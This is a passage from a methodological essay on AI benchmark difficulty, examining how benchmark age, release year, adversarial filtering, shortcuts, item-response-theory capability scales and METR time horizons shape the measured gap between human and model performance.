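A jump caused by a change in design stays at the same release year, while one caused by age moves along with the newest benchmarks. If general progress also took 5 points a year off every gap, all the 2021 figures would be 10 points lower, but the jumps would be in the same places. A sudden advance in models would instead lower the gaps on old and new benchmarks in the same year. Davenport's argument about tuberculosis has the same form, since a decline that starts in many age groups at once suggests an effect of the date.

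Gradual curves are harder to interpret. Bell warns that what a curve means depends on the straight-line trend underneath it, which remains unknown. Suppose repeated plots show that age narrows the gap by 4 points less in a benchmark's second year than in its first, and by 3 points less in its third year than in its second. Age could have narrowed the gap by 7, 3 and 0 points in those three years, or by 20, 16 and 13. The curve shows that the yearly benefit of age is shrinking, but not how large it is.

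A curve can still be useful when combined with a modest assumption. If age never makes a gap wider, the gain in the third year can't be below zero, so the gain in the first year must be at least 7 points. Fosse and Winship describe a similar analysis of US homicide rates. The assumption that the effect of age rises during adolescence and falls after young adulthood was enough to leave only a narrow range for the effects of date and birth year.

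### What age, release year and date stand for

The passage of time does not itself make a benchmark easier. Bell makes the same point about people, noting that death rates rose during the Second World War because of the war, not because of the years themselves. Fosse and Winship quote the sociologist Clifford Clogg, who called age, period and cohort "merely indicators of other variables".

A benchmark's age is mainly a proxy for the effort and exposure specific to that benchmark. Its release year is a proxy for design practice, including how builders choose items and who sets the human baseline. The measurement date is a proxy for general progress and for changes in how researchers test models. So r is an average over benchmarks that received very different amounts of attention, such as SQuAD and the Winograd Schema Challenge, rather than a fixed property of ageing.

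The categories also overlap. Large pre-trained models raised scores on old and new benchmarks alike, which is an effect of the date. But builders also designed later benchmarks to test these stronger models, which affected the difficulty of those benchmarks. Exposure depends on both age and date, because old test items on the web help a model only if developers train it on web text. The simple model leaves out this interaction because it assumes that an extra year of age has the same effect at every date. Fosse and Winship note that adding such interactions makes the identification problem worse.

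Winship and Harding propose measuring the causes through which the variables act. If researchers can measure all of these causes for one variable, they can identify the effects of all three. Age is probably the best candidate for benchmarks, because it seems to act through only a few causes. Researchers would need to know how much work went into each benchmark, how much of it ended up in training data, and how far each raised the scores. They could then check whether any bends related to age remained after accounting for effort and exposure. If some did, the measurements would have missed something. Finding none wouldn't prove the measurements complete, because a missing cause that grew steadily with age would leave no bend.

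## Difficulty: whether newer benchmarks are harder

A direct measurement of difficulty would give d, the rate at which difficulty rises with release year in the linear model. But "harder" can mean harder for people, for one particular model, or for the best models available when the benchmark came out.

Scores from the best models of each year cannot show whether newer benchmarks are harder, because the models change too. If a school sets each year's exam so that the top pupil gets half marks, the top mark will stay the same however much harder the exams become. Researchers can compare the difficulty of benchmarks from different years only if they keep the test-taker the same, either by testing similar people under similar conditions or by running the same model on every benchmark.

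Comparing benchmarks by running one model on all of them is difficult. A benchmark's builders may have used that model to choose its items, as some did with BERT through adversarial filtering. A weak model also scores at chance on every very hard benchmark, so its scores can't show which is hardest. Older models can also be unavailable or hard to run. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, moved to a new set of tasks in January 2026 but re-estimated only 14 of the 33 models it had measured before. According to *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026), some of the others were no longer publicly available, and some, such as GPT-2 and GPT-3, would have needed significant changes to the software that lets a model use tools.

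### Difficulty for people

The General-Purpose AI Policy Lab updated its collection of human scores for *A four axis Bayesian Epoch Capabilities Index* (2026). It sorts the scores into groups, including "average humans", who are mostly crowd workers and volunteers. The table lists all the benchmarks with a score for that group, in order of release.

| Benchmark | Released | Average humans (%) |
|---|---|---|
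| TriviaQA | 2017 | 79.7 |
| OpenBookQA | 2018 | 92.0 |
| BoolQ | 2019 | 90.0 |
| SuperGLUE | 2019 | 89.8 |
| ARC-AGI | 2019 | 77.0 |
| MMLU | 2020 | 34.5 |
| CommonsenseQA 2.0 | 2022 | 90.3 |
| ScienceQA | 2022 | 88.4 |
| BIG-Bench Hard | 2022 | 67.7 |
| SimpleBench | 2024 | 83.7 |
| VPCT | 2025 | 99.9 |
| ARC-AGI-2 | 2025 | 60.0 |

The average human score is about 86% for the five benchmarks up to 2019 and about 75% for the seven since then. Most of that difference comes from MMLU, and without it the later average is about 82%. These averages are therefore weak evidence that benchmarks have become harder for ordinary people.

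But the table leaves out the hardest recent benchmarks, because researchers rarely test ordinary people on them. On GPQA Diamond, highly skilled people who had or were pursuing PhDs in other fields scored 21.9%, below the 25% expected from guessing. Even specialists miss many GPQA Diamond questions and most FrontierMath questions. Benchmark builders have added tests that need expert knowledge, but they also still produce tests that almost anyone can pass, such as VPCT, which covers visual physics. The hardest benchmarks for people have become much harder, but the typical new benchmark may be no harder than older ones.

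### One scale for models and benchmarks

When no single model is suitable for comparing how hard benchmarks are for machines, researchers can combine the scores of many models. The method, item response theory, comes from educational testing, where it was designed to compare students who sat different exams. It places each student's ability and each question's difficulty on the same scale, and the chance of a right answer depends on the difference between them. A student who does well on a hard exam gets a higher ability estimate than one who does equally well on an easy exam.

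*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, by researchers at Epoch AI and Google DeepMind, applies this idea to whole benchmarks instead of single questions. The formula is:

score = σ(α(C − D))

C is a model's capability and D is a benchmark's difficulty. σ is the logistic function, σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e^(−x)), an S-shaped curve that turns any number into a score between 0 and 100%. A model whose capability equals the benchmark's difficulty should score 50%. The slope α determines how quickly scores rise as capability passes difficulty.

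The researchers fitted the formula to 1,324 scores of 179 models on 38 benchmarks. These scores cover only about a fifth of the possible pairs of model and benchmark, but the method doesn't need a score for every pair. For example, suppose that all the slopes are 1, model A scores 88% on an old benchmark and 50% on a middle one, and model B scores 88% on the middle one and 50% on a new one. Since σ(2) is about 88%, each benchmark is 2 units harder than the one before it. The new benchmark is therefore 4 units harder than the old one, even though neither model was tested on both.

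The scores alone don't determine the scale's zero point or unit, because the model would fit them equally well if every capability and difficulty were raised by 1, or if they were all doubled and the slopes halved. The researchers therefore gave WinoGrande, a large set of Winograd-style sentences from 2019, a difficulty of 0 and a slope of 1. They also tried using other benchmarks instead, and the estimates changed very little.

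The formula gives the expected scores below. The easy benchmark is WinoGrande, and the hard one is hypothetical, with a difficulty of 3 and a slope of 1. The capabilities are the published estimates.

| Model | Capability | Expected score on WinoGrande | Expected score on the hard benchmark |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 2.0 | 1.40 | 80% | 17% |
| GPT-4 (March 2023) | 1.60 | 83% | 20% |
| GPT-4o | 1.77 | 85% | 23% |
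| GPT-5 (high) | 2.65 | 93% | 41% |

GPT-4's expected score is σ(1.60 − 0) = 83% on the easy benchmark and σ(1.60 − 3) = 20% on the hard one. From GPT-4 to GPT-5, the same gain in capability raises the expected score by 10 points on the easy benchmark and by 21 on the hard one.

The formula also shows why scores at launch are misleading. If one benchmark of difficulty 1.60 were released alongside GPT-4 and another of difficulty 2.65 alongside GPT-5, both with a slope of 1, each model would score 50% on the benchmark released with it. But GPT-4 would score only 26% on the later one.

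### What the estimates show

The estimated difficulty of benchmarks rises with their release date. The fit doesn't use dates, so the method doesn't force this result. Estimated capabilities rise too, by about 0.55 units a year for the best models.

The researchers warn that they have probably overestimated the difficulty of the newest benchmarks, because few models do well on them. When every model scores near zero, a wide range of difficulties fits the data. A score of 5% means α(C − D) is about −2.9. If GPT-5 gets that score, the difficulty D is about 5.6 if the slope α is 1, but only 3.6 if α is 3. Telling these cases apart requires models with clearly different scores, which may not exist yet for a new benchmark.

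The estimates also cover very few old benchmarks. More than half of the benchmarks in the data date from 2024 or 2025, and only two came out before 2018. Of the eleven benchmarks in the table of 2019 scores, the data include only SuperGLUE and HellaSwag, both from 2019. So the fit can't show whether the 2019 benchmarks were harder than SQuAD or RACE, as the 2019 plot seemed to suggest.

The old benchmarks in the data aren't typical either. Nearly all the data are from 2023 or later, and by then developers had stopped reporting scores on most benchmarks from the 2010s. The ones they still reported were probably among the hardest of their time. If so, difficulty has risen more steeply than estimated.

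Epoch AI maintains an updated version of the scale, called the Epoch Capabilities Index. It drew on 41 benchmarks in mid-2026, and it now gives a range of plausible values for each benchmark's difficulty instead of a single number. It uses different units, with Claude 3.5 Sonnet set at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. The index includes a model only if at least four of its scores are between 10% and 90%. This excludes models with too little usable data, but almost every model can still score near zero on a new benchmark.

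ARC-AGI, a set of abstract visual puzzles released in November 2019, has the same estimated difficulty in the current index (145.4) as WeirdML, a set of unusual machine-learning tasks released in January 2025. Epoch AI's expected scores show that their slopes differ.

| Capability on the index | WeirdML (2025, slope 0.08) | ARC-AGI (2019, slope 0.21) |
|---|---|---|
| 140 | 39% | 25% |
| 145 | 49% | 48% |
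| 150 | 59% | 72% |

ARC-AGI is harder than WeirdML for a model at 140, but WeirdML is harder for a model at 150. Which benchmark is harder can therefore depend on the model. One pair can't overturn a trend across dozens of benchmarks, but it shows that an old benchmark isn't necessarily easy.

### When an old benchmark only looks easy

The bigger problem is that years of work on an old benchmark, or leaked questions, can make it look easier than it is. In the example with models A and B, suppose A would have scored 73% on the old benchmark if it had never seen the questions. Since σ(1) is about 73%, the old benchmark is only 1 unit easier than the middle one, but the 15 extra points make it look 2 units easier. At 0.55 units a year, that error equals almost two years of progress by the best models.

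Exposure affects the comparison of difficulty only if it raises scores more on older benchmarks. If it raised scores equally on every benchmark (in log-odds, with equal slopes), all the models would look more capable, but the differences in difficulty would stay the same. Older benchmarks have had more time to leak, though, and most of the models used to estimate their difficulty in this fit came out years after the benchmarks did. In the linear model, the estimate of d therefore includes some of r, the effect of age.

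*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* tests for this kind of distortion. It calls a benchmark "optimized-for" if at least one major developer had reported a score on it, and it estimates each model's capability twice, once from nine such benchmarks and once from ten that no major developer had reported. The estimates from the optimized-for set were 0.12 units higher, equivalent to two to three months of progress. Random splits of the benchmarks often produced differences that large, with p-values from 0.10 to 0.37.

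This is mildly reassuring about recent benchmarks but not older ones, because the researchers used only benchmarks from 2024 onwards. They excluded earlier ones because the benchmarks that no developer reports tend to be newer and harder, so a comparison across all years would have mixed up optimisation with difficulty. Reporting a score is also a crude sign of optimisation, since a developer can report a score without having tried to raise it.

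Epoch AI took scores for some older benchmarks from developers' own reports, and it acknowledges that developers may pick the results that flatter their models. It limits this problem by running its own evaluations and using independent leaderboards. It also lists optimisation for particular benchmarks as a limitation of the index, and cites some evidence that developers of open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download, do this more than others.

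Guessing can distort the scale in the same direction. The formula in the 2025 paper runs from 0 to 100%, but a model that guesses on a four-option test gets about 25%. Many of the older benchmarks are multiple-choice, while the answers to newer ones such as FrontierMath are almost impossible to guess. Unless researchers first correct the scores for guessing, the older benchmarks will look easier than they are.

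Errors in the answer key have the opposite effect. If 8% of the official answers are wrong, a perfect model will score about 92%, and the formula will count the missing points as difficulty. This probably matters most for old benchmarks, where many models score near the maximum.

These distortions bias the estimate in different directions, and nobody can determine their total size from the fit alone. Some of the estimated rise is probably real, because GPQA and FrontierMath are recent and are hard for experts too, which leaks into training data can't explain. But the size of the rise is much less certain than its existence.

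### Tasks that are easy for people and hard for machines

Putting benchmarks on a single difficulty scale assumes that their order of difficulty is roughly the same for every test-taker. This assumption holds fairly well for models, which tend to be good and bad at similar things, but it fails when people are included because the order differs for them.

In 2026, the General-Purpose AI Policy Lab entered groups of people into the data as if they were models. The fit to all 38 benchmarks rated average people as more capable than domain experts. Most of the average people's scores came from common-sense tests, on which machines have historically done badly, so these scores counted as evidence of great ability. The experts had lost points on hard science tests.

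The lab then dropped 8 of the 38 benchmarks, keeping mainly technical and scientific ones. This produced a more sensible order.

| People tested | Place on the scale | When the best models passed them |
|---|---|---|
| Average people | 0.55 | Late 2022 |
| Skilled generalists | 1.54 | Early 2024 |
| Experts in the field | 2.54 | 2025 |
| Committees of such experts | 2.97 | Not yet |
| Top performers | 4.53 | Not yet |

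GPT-5, the strongest model in that data, was at 2.81, between a single expert and a committee. But these numbers are meaningful only for the benchmarks that remain. On the original scale, a test-taker with a capability of 0.55 would score about 63% on WinoGrande, while crowd workers voting as a group score 94%. Neither the differences between the two fits nor the benefit of voting is likely to explain this 31-point gap.

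The estimate for average people was too high partly because nobody had given them the hardest tests, so the fit had no low scores to bring it down. When the lab filled in guesses for some of the missing scores, most of the expert groups moved back above average people, but the estimate for average people was still too high.

Dropping benchmarks also makes it harder to compare old and new ones. The lab lists seven benchmarks with human scores as easy for people, and five of them (OpenBookQA, HellaSwag, WinoGrande, PIQA and ARC-AGI) are from 2018 or 2019. Those five are about half of the pre-2020 benchmarks in the data. A scale that places people sensibly therefore provides little information about the older benchmarks.

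The lab's later version, *A four axis Bayesian Epoch Capabilities Index*, keeps all the benchmarks but rates every test-taker on four abilities instead of one. Each benchmark depends on the four abilities in different proportions and has its own minimum score expected from guessing. The lab named the abilities after the benchmarks that depend on them most: fluid intelligence, scientific knowledge and reasoning, agentic capabilities (carrying out long tasks) and "legacy QA", whose benchmarks are mainly older question-answering tests. The four-ability version predicted held-out scores much better than a single-ability version.

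Old question-answering benchmarks thus seem to measure something partly different from new ones, which makes it less meaningful to ask how much harder the new ones are. The data are also sparse, with only 6% of the possible scores available. The fit produced a single set of abilities only after the lab added assumptions, such as that a domain expert is at least as good as a skilled generalist at everything.

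The eight benchmarks that most clearly define legacy QA had last been run on models from mid-2024 or earlier, most of which scored around 90%. No frontier model had been tested on them. People still rank above machines on legacy QA, but the lab attributes that ranking to the missing tests. It suggests running the old benchmarks on current models, which would be cheap, and says researchers would learn more about old benchmarks this way than by refining the statistics again.

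### How long the task takes a person

Human working time measures a task's difficulty without relying on machine scores. If the solution to a task that takes an expert four hours leaks into a model's training data, the model may score higher, but the task still takes an expert four hours.

METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* measures what models can do by how long tasks take people. Skilled professionals attempt tasks in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and METR defines each task's length as the geometric mean of the successful times. An AI agent then tries each task six times, and METR fits a logistic curve that predicts the agent's chance of success from the task's length. The 50% time horizon is the length at which that chance is 50%. It measures the difficulty of the tasks rather than the agent's working time, and an agent usually finishes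 them several times faster than a person.

GPT-5 had a time horizon of about 2 hours and 17 minutes. Of the tasks that take people between 90 minutes and 3 hours, it always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. So tasks that take people a similar amount of time can differ greatly in difficulty for a machine.

*On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) used item response theory to compare how long tasks take humans with how difficult they are for machines, across 228 tasks and 26 AI systems. Machine difficulty barely changed between tasks of 2 minutes and tasks of 30 minutes. Outside that range, it rose steadily with the logarithm of human time. Extending a model's horizon from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than extending it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. A benchmark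 of half-hour tasks may also be barely harder for machines than one of five-minute tasks.

The horizons have grown so quickly that METR has had trouble measuring them. Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, gives an estimate of about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, with a 95% interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. Cotra, who works at METR, explains that there are few very long tasks and that the figures for how long they take humans are more often guesses. In May 2026 METR added a notice that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with its tasks at the time.

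METR's November update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), added tasks estimated to take people far longer than the original ones, along with more open-ended work, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), citing The Information, reports that models such as GPT-6 Astra can now finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the length of tasks models can finish doubles roughly every 3.6 months.

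METR's newer task sets are therefore clearly harder than its older ones when measured by how long people take, which a model's exposure to the tests can't affect. METR made them harder because models had become too capable for the old ones. Outside METR's work, the extremes differ just as clearly. People solve a typical Winograd schema almost at once, while teams of students and experts left most of the FrontierMath problems unsolved after four and a half hours. For most benchmarks in between, nobody has published comparable times.

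The human times also contain errors. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, reran METR's analysis with allowances for failed human attempts, small samples and guessed times. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation, but the horizons were less stable. Counting failed attempts raised them by 28–47%, and a systematic error as large as the typical difference between people would raise or lower them by a factor of 2.3. METR may also have given harder tasks to stronger people, which would make those tasks look shorter than they are. ErnestScribbler could not test this without more data. Such a bias would affect any comparison of old and new benchmarks, since the newer ones more often rely on experts.

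The time a task takes people also doesn't capture some kinds of difficulty. In the November update, METR asked models to design new evaluations, and its staff judged none of the results useful, according to Newsroom America. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. These tasks are probably hard more because of the judgment they need than because of their length.

### Rating what a task demands

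Researchers can also rate the questions directly. *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power* (Zhou et al., 2025) provides 18 rubrics for this. Each rubric covers one demand, such as specialised knowledge or reasoning, and rates it from 0 upwards. A language model applies the rubrics, so rating thousands of questions costs little.

The ratings are useful for comparing years because they don't depend on how well any model does, so years of work on an old benchmark don't change them. Researchers can apply the same rubrics to a benchmark from 2016 and one from 2026. The ratings also separate different kinds of difficulty, so they could show whether new benchmarks require more reasoning or just more specialised knowledge.

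A rubric rates what a question appears to demand, which may be more than a machine needs to answer it. The Story Cloze Test would probably get a moderate rating for understanding people and events, yet a simple classifier did fairly well on it without reading the stories. Ratings could therefore overstate the difficulty of any benchmark with shortcuts. They would be most useful alongside a fixed model's scores, because a benchmark with high ratings and surprisingly high scores may have shortcuts or leaked questions.

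## Selection at release: benchmarks built to defeat the models of their day

The benchmarks in a gap plot overrepresent tasks that models did poorly on when the benchmarks were released. Researchers rarely publish a benchmark that current models already pass, because it would be of little use for measuring progress. Storks and colleagues describe a cycle in which the best models on one generation of benchmarks become the starting point for the next. Some builders go further and use the models to choose the questions.

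### SWAG and HellaSwag

Zellers and colleagues developed adversarial filtering for SWAG, the 2018 benchmark of video captions. They wanted to avoid the stylistic giveaways that people leave when they write wrong answers. The method worked as follows:

1. They took two consecutive captions from a video and used the second one as the right ending.
2. A language model wrote 1,023 wrong endings for each question.
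3. They trained simple classifiers on part of the data to tell real endings from generated ones by style, for example by length and common words.
4. In the rest of the data, they swapped wrong endings that the classifiers spotted easily for more convincing ones.
5. They repeated steps 3 and 4 on new random splits until the classifiers' accuracy had dropped from about 60% to near chance.
6. Crowd workers compared the endings, and the researchers dropped generated ones that the workers judged to be gibberish or better than the real one.

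When SWAG was released, people scored 88% on it and the best models scored less than 60%. BERT soon scored over 86%. *HellaSwag* (Zellers, Holtzman and colleagues, 2019) investigated why. BERT still scored 74.8% when it saw only the endings, and 60.4% when the words in those endings were also shuffled. The best model built on ELMo, an older language model, had scored 59% with the full question.

The researchers then ran the filter again with BERT as the classifier. When SWAG's original language model generated the wrong endings, BERT's accuracy never fell below about 75%, because even the most convincing endings differed too much from human writing. When GPT, a stronger language model, generated them, BERT's accuracy fell below 30%, close to the 25% expected from guessing.

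HellaSwag therefore used GPT to write the wrong endings and BERT to filter them. It also added passages from how-to articles. BERT scored 47.3% and people scored 95.6%, a gap of about 48 points at launch. SWAG's gap at launch had been about 29 points, although the task was much the same. By October 2019, RoBERTa, a version of BERT with improved training, had reached 85.2% on HellaSwag.

### WinoGrande and Humanity's Last Exam

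Sakaguchi, Le Bras and colleagues (2019), in *WinoGrande*, applied filtering to Winograd-style sentences, but removed whole questions instead of wrong answers. Crowd workers wrote about 77,000 questions in pairs, and 53,000 passed a check by other workers. The researchers trained RoBERTa on 6,000 of these and used it to convert each of the other 47,000 into a list of numbers. They then repeated three steps:

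1. Train 64 simple classifiers to predict the answer from these numbers, each on a random sample of 10,000 questions.
2. Test each classifier on the questions outside its sample.
3. Remove up to 500 of the questions that at least 75% of the classifiers got right, starting with the easiest.

The process stopped when fewer than 500 questions qualified for removal or fewer than 10,000 remained. It left 12,282 questions, about a quarter of those that entered the filter. In one discarded question, a monkey enjoys some balls and ignores some blocks, and the solver must choose which toy he finds exciting. A model can answer by matching the positive word "exciting" to the toy described in positive terms. It's debatable whether this is a shortcut, since knowing that animals play with what excites them is arguably common sense.

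People scored 94.0% on the filtered questions and RoBERTa scored 79.1%. RoBERTa needed about 41,000 training questions to reach that score, including many that the filter had discarded. When the researchers trained it only on filtered questions, it did no better than chance.

*Humanity's Last Exam* (2025) applied the same principle to questions written by experts, with $500,000 in prizes for the best ones. Each question first went to several leading models, four if it included an image and six if it was text-only. A question passed only if every model got it wrong, except that one model could get a multiple-choice question right. The organisers logged over 70,000 attempts, and about 13,000 questions got past the models and went to expert reviewers. The public version has 2,500 questions.

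At launch, the four screening models with published scores got between 2.7% and 8.0%. The paper calls the low scores "partially by design". They were above zero because a model can fail a question on one attempt and get it right on the next.

### Why a constant launch gap tilts the plot

In the linear model from the section on age and release year, at launch the measurement date t equals the release year c, so the launch gap is m + (d − p)·c. If builders always aim for the same launch gap, d must equal p, which means difficulty rises as fast as models improve.

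The slope of a plot made at one date is d + r, which then equals p + r. Even if nobody works on any particular benchmark, so that r = 0, the slope is p, and the plot slopes upward as long as models keep improving. Older benchmarks have smaller gaps because models have had longer to improve since those benchmarks came out.

Filtering makes this pattern likely, because the filter gets stronger as models do. Phang, Chen and colleagues (2021), in *Adversarially Constructed Evaluation Sets Are More Challenging, but May Not Be Fair*, ran a version of WinoGrande's filter with 18 models. When the filtering model was stronger, the tested models scored lower on the remaining questions. *Adversarial NLI* (2019) describes the same process with human writers, who tried to fool a model in three rounds. The model became more robust and the questions harder with each round.

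The table shows launch gaps for five benchmarks.

| Benchmark | Released | Human (%) | Best model at launch (%) | Launch gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SQuAD 1.0 (F1) | 2016 | 86.8 | 51.0 | 35.8 |
| RACE | 2017 | 73.3 | 44.1 | 29.2 |
| SWAG | 2018 | 88.0 | 59.1 | 28.9 |
| HellaSwag | 2019 | 95.6 | 47.3 | 48.3 |
| WinoGrande | 2019 | 94.0 | 79.1 | 14.9 |

Launch gaps vary a lot, but the argument requires only that they not rise or fall steadily over the years, and these five show no clear trend. This is weak evidence, because there are only five benchmarks and their builders didn't all try equally hard to beat them. SQuAD's makers used a fairly simple model, while WinoGrande's used one of the best available.

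The 2019 scores allow another rough check. Across the eleven benchmarks in the earlier table, the average gap is about 17 points for BERT, which came out in October 2018, and about 8 for the best models a year later, so r + p was about 9 points a year. The slope of the plot, d + r, was also about 9, so d and p must have been roughly equal.

Selection at launch could therefore explain the whole tilt, but so could a mixture of selection and benchmark-specific effort. The result also depends heavily on HellaSwag, which used BERT as its filter. Without HellaSwag, the yearly fall is about 6 points and the slope about 10, which would mean that difficulty rose faster than models improved.

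Adversarial filtering in the strict sense explains little of the jump in 2019. Storks and colleagues describe only one of the five 2019 benchmarks in that table, HellaSwag, as filtered. Without it, the best models' average gap on the 2019 benchmarks rises from about 20 points to 22. SWAG was also filtered, yet machines had overtaken people on it by October 2019. The broader habit of publishing only benchmarks that current models fail is a more plausible cause.

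### Hard for this year's models, or simply hard

A model can fail a question because the question is hard, because it happens to hit that model's particular weaknesses, or because the official answer is wrong. Selecting questions only by whether the model failed keeps all three kinds.

There is good evidence that questions filtered to defeat certain models are also hard for others. BERT was used to filter HellaSwag's questions, yet it still had the best score at launch. The best ELMo-based model, which was not used in the filtering, scored 59% on SWAG but only 33% on HellaSwag. Grok 2 was not used to screen questions for *Humanity's Last Exam* but scored only 3.0%, between GPT-4o (2.7%) and Claude 3.5 Sonnet (4.1%), which were both used.

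Selecting questions that a particular model gets wrong seems to lower that model's score more than other models' scores. Phang and colleagues found this on two benchmarks for which people had written questions that a particular model would get wrong. Results on HellaSwag, which was filtered using BERT, fit the same pattern. RoBERTa has the same architecture as BERT, yet it scored 38 points higher on HellaSwag. Its lead was at most 16 points on the other benchmarks for which the 2019 survey lists both models.

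Part of a filtered benchmark's difficulty probably disappears when the next model arrives. The gap would then shrink soon after release even if nobody worked on the benchmark. In the linear model, this would look like an effect of age and count towards r, although neither effort nor exposure caused it.

Flawed questions are a more serious problem, and they caused much of HellaSwag's original difficulty. When Zellers and colleagues first filtered its video captions, BERT's accuracy fell to 25.5%, but people scored only 60% because many of the "wrong" endings were plausible. Crowd workers flagged the realistic ones over several rounds, and the researchers replaced them. People then scored 94%, while BERT scored 51.7% on the final test.

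Filtering out the questions that models answer correctly concentrates errors in those that remain. Suppose that 20 of 1,000 candidate questions have a wrong official answer, which the models never give. If the models correctly answer 80% of the other 980, the filter leaves 196 sound questions and 20 flawed ones, so the error rate rises from 2% to 9%. If stronger models correctly answer 95% of the sound questions, only 49 of those remain, and the error rate is 29%. Unless reviewers catch them, the same number of mistakes therefore makes up a larger share of the benchmark as models improve.

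For *Humanity's Last Exam*, reviewers did not have to check a solution fully if doing so would take more than five minutes. After later audits and corrections, the organisers estimated that experts disagreed with 15.4% of the answers in the public set. For a set of questions in biology, chemistry and health, the figure was about 18%, or 25% if one dissenting reviewer was enough to count as disagreement. Disagreement does not always mean that an answer is wrong, and *Humanity's Last Exam* reports similar rates for other expert-level benchmarks. Without a comparable set of unscreened questions, it is hard to tell how much the screening contributed to the disagreement.

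Filtering can also change what a benchmark tests. WinoGrande's filter often removed only one version of a Winograd pair, leaving the other without the protection that pairing gives against word association. Sakaguchi and colleagues say that about a third of the remaining questions have no partner. Kocijan and colleagues put the share at slightly more than half, and argue that many of the sentences aren't proper Winograd schemas. *What Will it Take to Fix Benchmarking in Natural Language Understanding?* (2021) recommends pursuing consistent answers, broad coverage and enough questions directly rather than through filtering.

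### Shortcuts in older benchmarks

Older benchmarks often had the opposite defect, with questions easier than their builders intended. In textual entailment, a system reads one sentence (the premise) and decides whether a second follows from it, contradicts it or does neither. *Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Data* (2018) showed that a simple classifier could do well without seeing the premise.

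The classifier could do this because crowd workers wrote in predictable ways. To contradict a premise about a woman selling bamboo sticks, one worker wrote that she is "not taking money for any of her sticks". Words like "not" and "nobody" are therefore signs of a contradiction. Storks and colleagues report that a classifier that used only the presence of negation scored 61% on another entailment benchmark.

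Questions about images can have similar flaws. Manjunatha, Saini and Davis (2018), in *Explicit Bias Discovery in Visual Question Answering Models*, found that a model could answer about 48% of the questions in the first version of VQA, a popular benchmark, without the image. If the question is what colour the grass is, "green" is a good guess. A second version was meant to remove such patterns, but the model still answered about 43%. Similarly, the style classifier that chose correctly 72.4% of the time on the Story Cloze Test was given only the two endings.

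These scores don't show how much shortcuts reduced the gap, because a strong model might have answered many of the same questions without them. The BERT-based system that Li, Ding and Liu tested on the Story Cloze Test lost only 1.5 points on the version without the stylistic giveaway. On SWAG, BERT seems to have depended heavily on the style of the endings. So shortcuts probably made the gap look much too small on some older benchmarks and barely affected it on others.

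New benchmarks became harder for machines as builders learned to remove shortcuts, and that increase in difficulty counts towards d in the linear model. The new benchmarks don't necessarily require more reasoning from someone who reads the whole question. Newer data can also contain shortcuts. *Hypothesis-only Biases in Large Language Model-Elicited Natural Language Inference* (2024) found them in entailment questions written by language models.

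### The Winograd Schema Challenge and WinoGrande

In the 2019 survey, WinoGrande had a smaller gap between human and machine performance than the much older Winograd Schema Challenge, the opposite of what we would expect if filtering makes benchmarks harder. Storks and colleagues attribute this to the older benchmark's small size and expert authorship.

The amount of training data is probably the main reason. WinoGrande came with about 41,000 training questions, while the Winograd Schema Challenge had no training set of its own. When trained on only 640 of them, RoBERTa scored 58.6% on WinoGrande, about 35 points below the human score. The gap on the Winograd Schema Challenge was about 22.5 points if the 72.5% from May 2019 was still the best score.

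Sakaguchi and colleagues also tested RoBERTa on both benchmarks after the same training. They gave both tests to crowd workers, who scored 96.5% on the Winograd Schema Challenge and 94.0% on WinoGrande. The gaps below use those human scores.

| RoBERTa's training questions | Winograd Schema Challenge (%) | Gap (points) | WinoGrande (%) | Gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| About 1,900 by undergraduates | 83.1 | 13.4 | 58.9 | 35.1 |
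| About 41,000 from WinoGrande | 90.1 | 6.4 | 79.1 | 14.9 |

With equal training, the filtered benchmark has a much larger gap. This comparison may exaggerate WinoGrande's gap, since RoBERTa was also part of the filter. BERT was not part of the filter, and after training on the undergraduates' questions it scored 72.2% on the Winograd Schema Challenge and 51.0% on WinoGrande, a drop nearly as large as RoBERTa's. But the two models are closely related, so this doesn't fully rule out a bias against RoBERTa.

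Once the 90.1% came out, a month after the survey's cut-off, the older benchmark had the smaller gap after all.

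## Research effort: whether attention closes the gap

Benchmark-specific effort, meaning work aimed at raising the score on one benchmark, may also have contributed to the tilt in the 2019 plot. Examples include tuning a model on the benchmark's training questions and writing software for its format. In the linear model, this effort counts towards r, the effect of age.

Nobody records how many hours researchers spend on a benchmark, so studies rely on proxies, none of which shows how much work went into an attempt. Leaderboard submissions are the closest to a count of attempts, but many benchmarks have no leaderboard, and a team may try many versions of a system before it submits one. Counts of papers that report a score cover more benchmarks but miss unpublished work at companies. Citations are easy to collect for almost any benchmark, and mentions in AI developers' reports show which benchmarks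 companies care about.

### Submissions and the gap in 2019

Storks and colleagues plotted the gaps against the number of leaderboard submissions as well as release year. Among benchmarks with few submissions, the gaps varied widely and showed no pattern. On the few benchmarks with far more submissions, machines outperformed people, and their lead grew with the number of submissions. Machines had made the most progress on SQuAD 1.1 and 2.0, the most popular benchmarks.

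This pattern fits the idea that attention closes gaps, but it depends on a handful of benchmarks. Two of them are versions of SQuAD that share most of their questions, so they are closer to one data point than two. SQuAD also has a very large training set. In another of the survey's plots, the best scores tended to be on benchmarks with more than 100,000 examples, while benchmarks with fewer than 1,000 had improved little, although this trend wasn't statistically significant either. A large training set helps models directly and probably also attracts researchers, so some of the progress that seems to come from SQuAD's popularity may come from its size.

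More submissions can also raise the best score by luck. Suppose that 100 teams submit equally good systems, each with a true accuracy of 85%. On a test of 500 questions, chance typically moves a score by about 1.6 points, and the best of the 100 scores will be about 4 points too high if the systems' errors are unrelated. On a test of 10,000 questions, roughly the size of SQuAD's, it will be only 0.9 points too high. Real systems make many of the same mistakes, so the effect is smaller. Luck therefore can't explain the machines' lead of 7.6 points on SQuAD 1.1, but it could matter on small benchmarks with many submissions.

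### Which benchmarks get the attention

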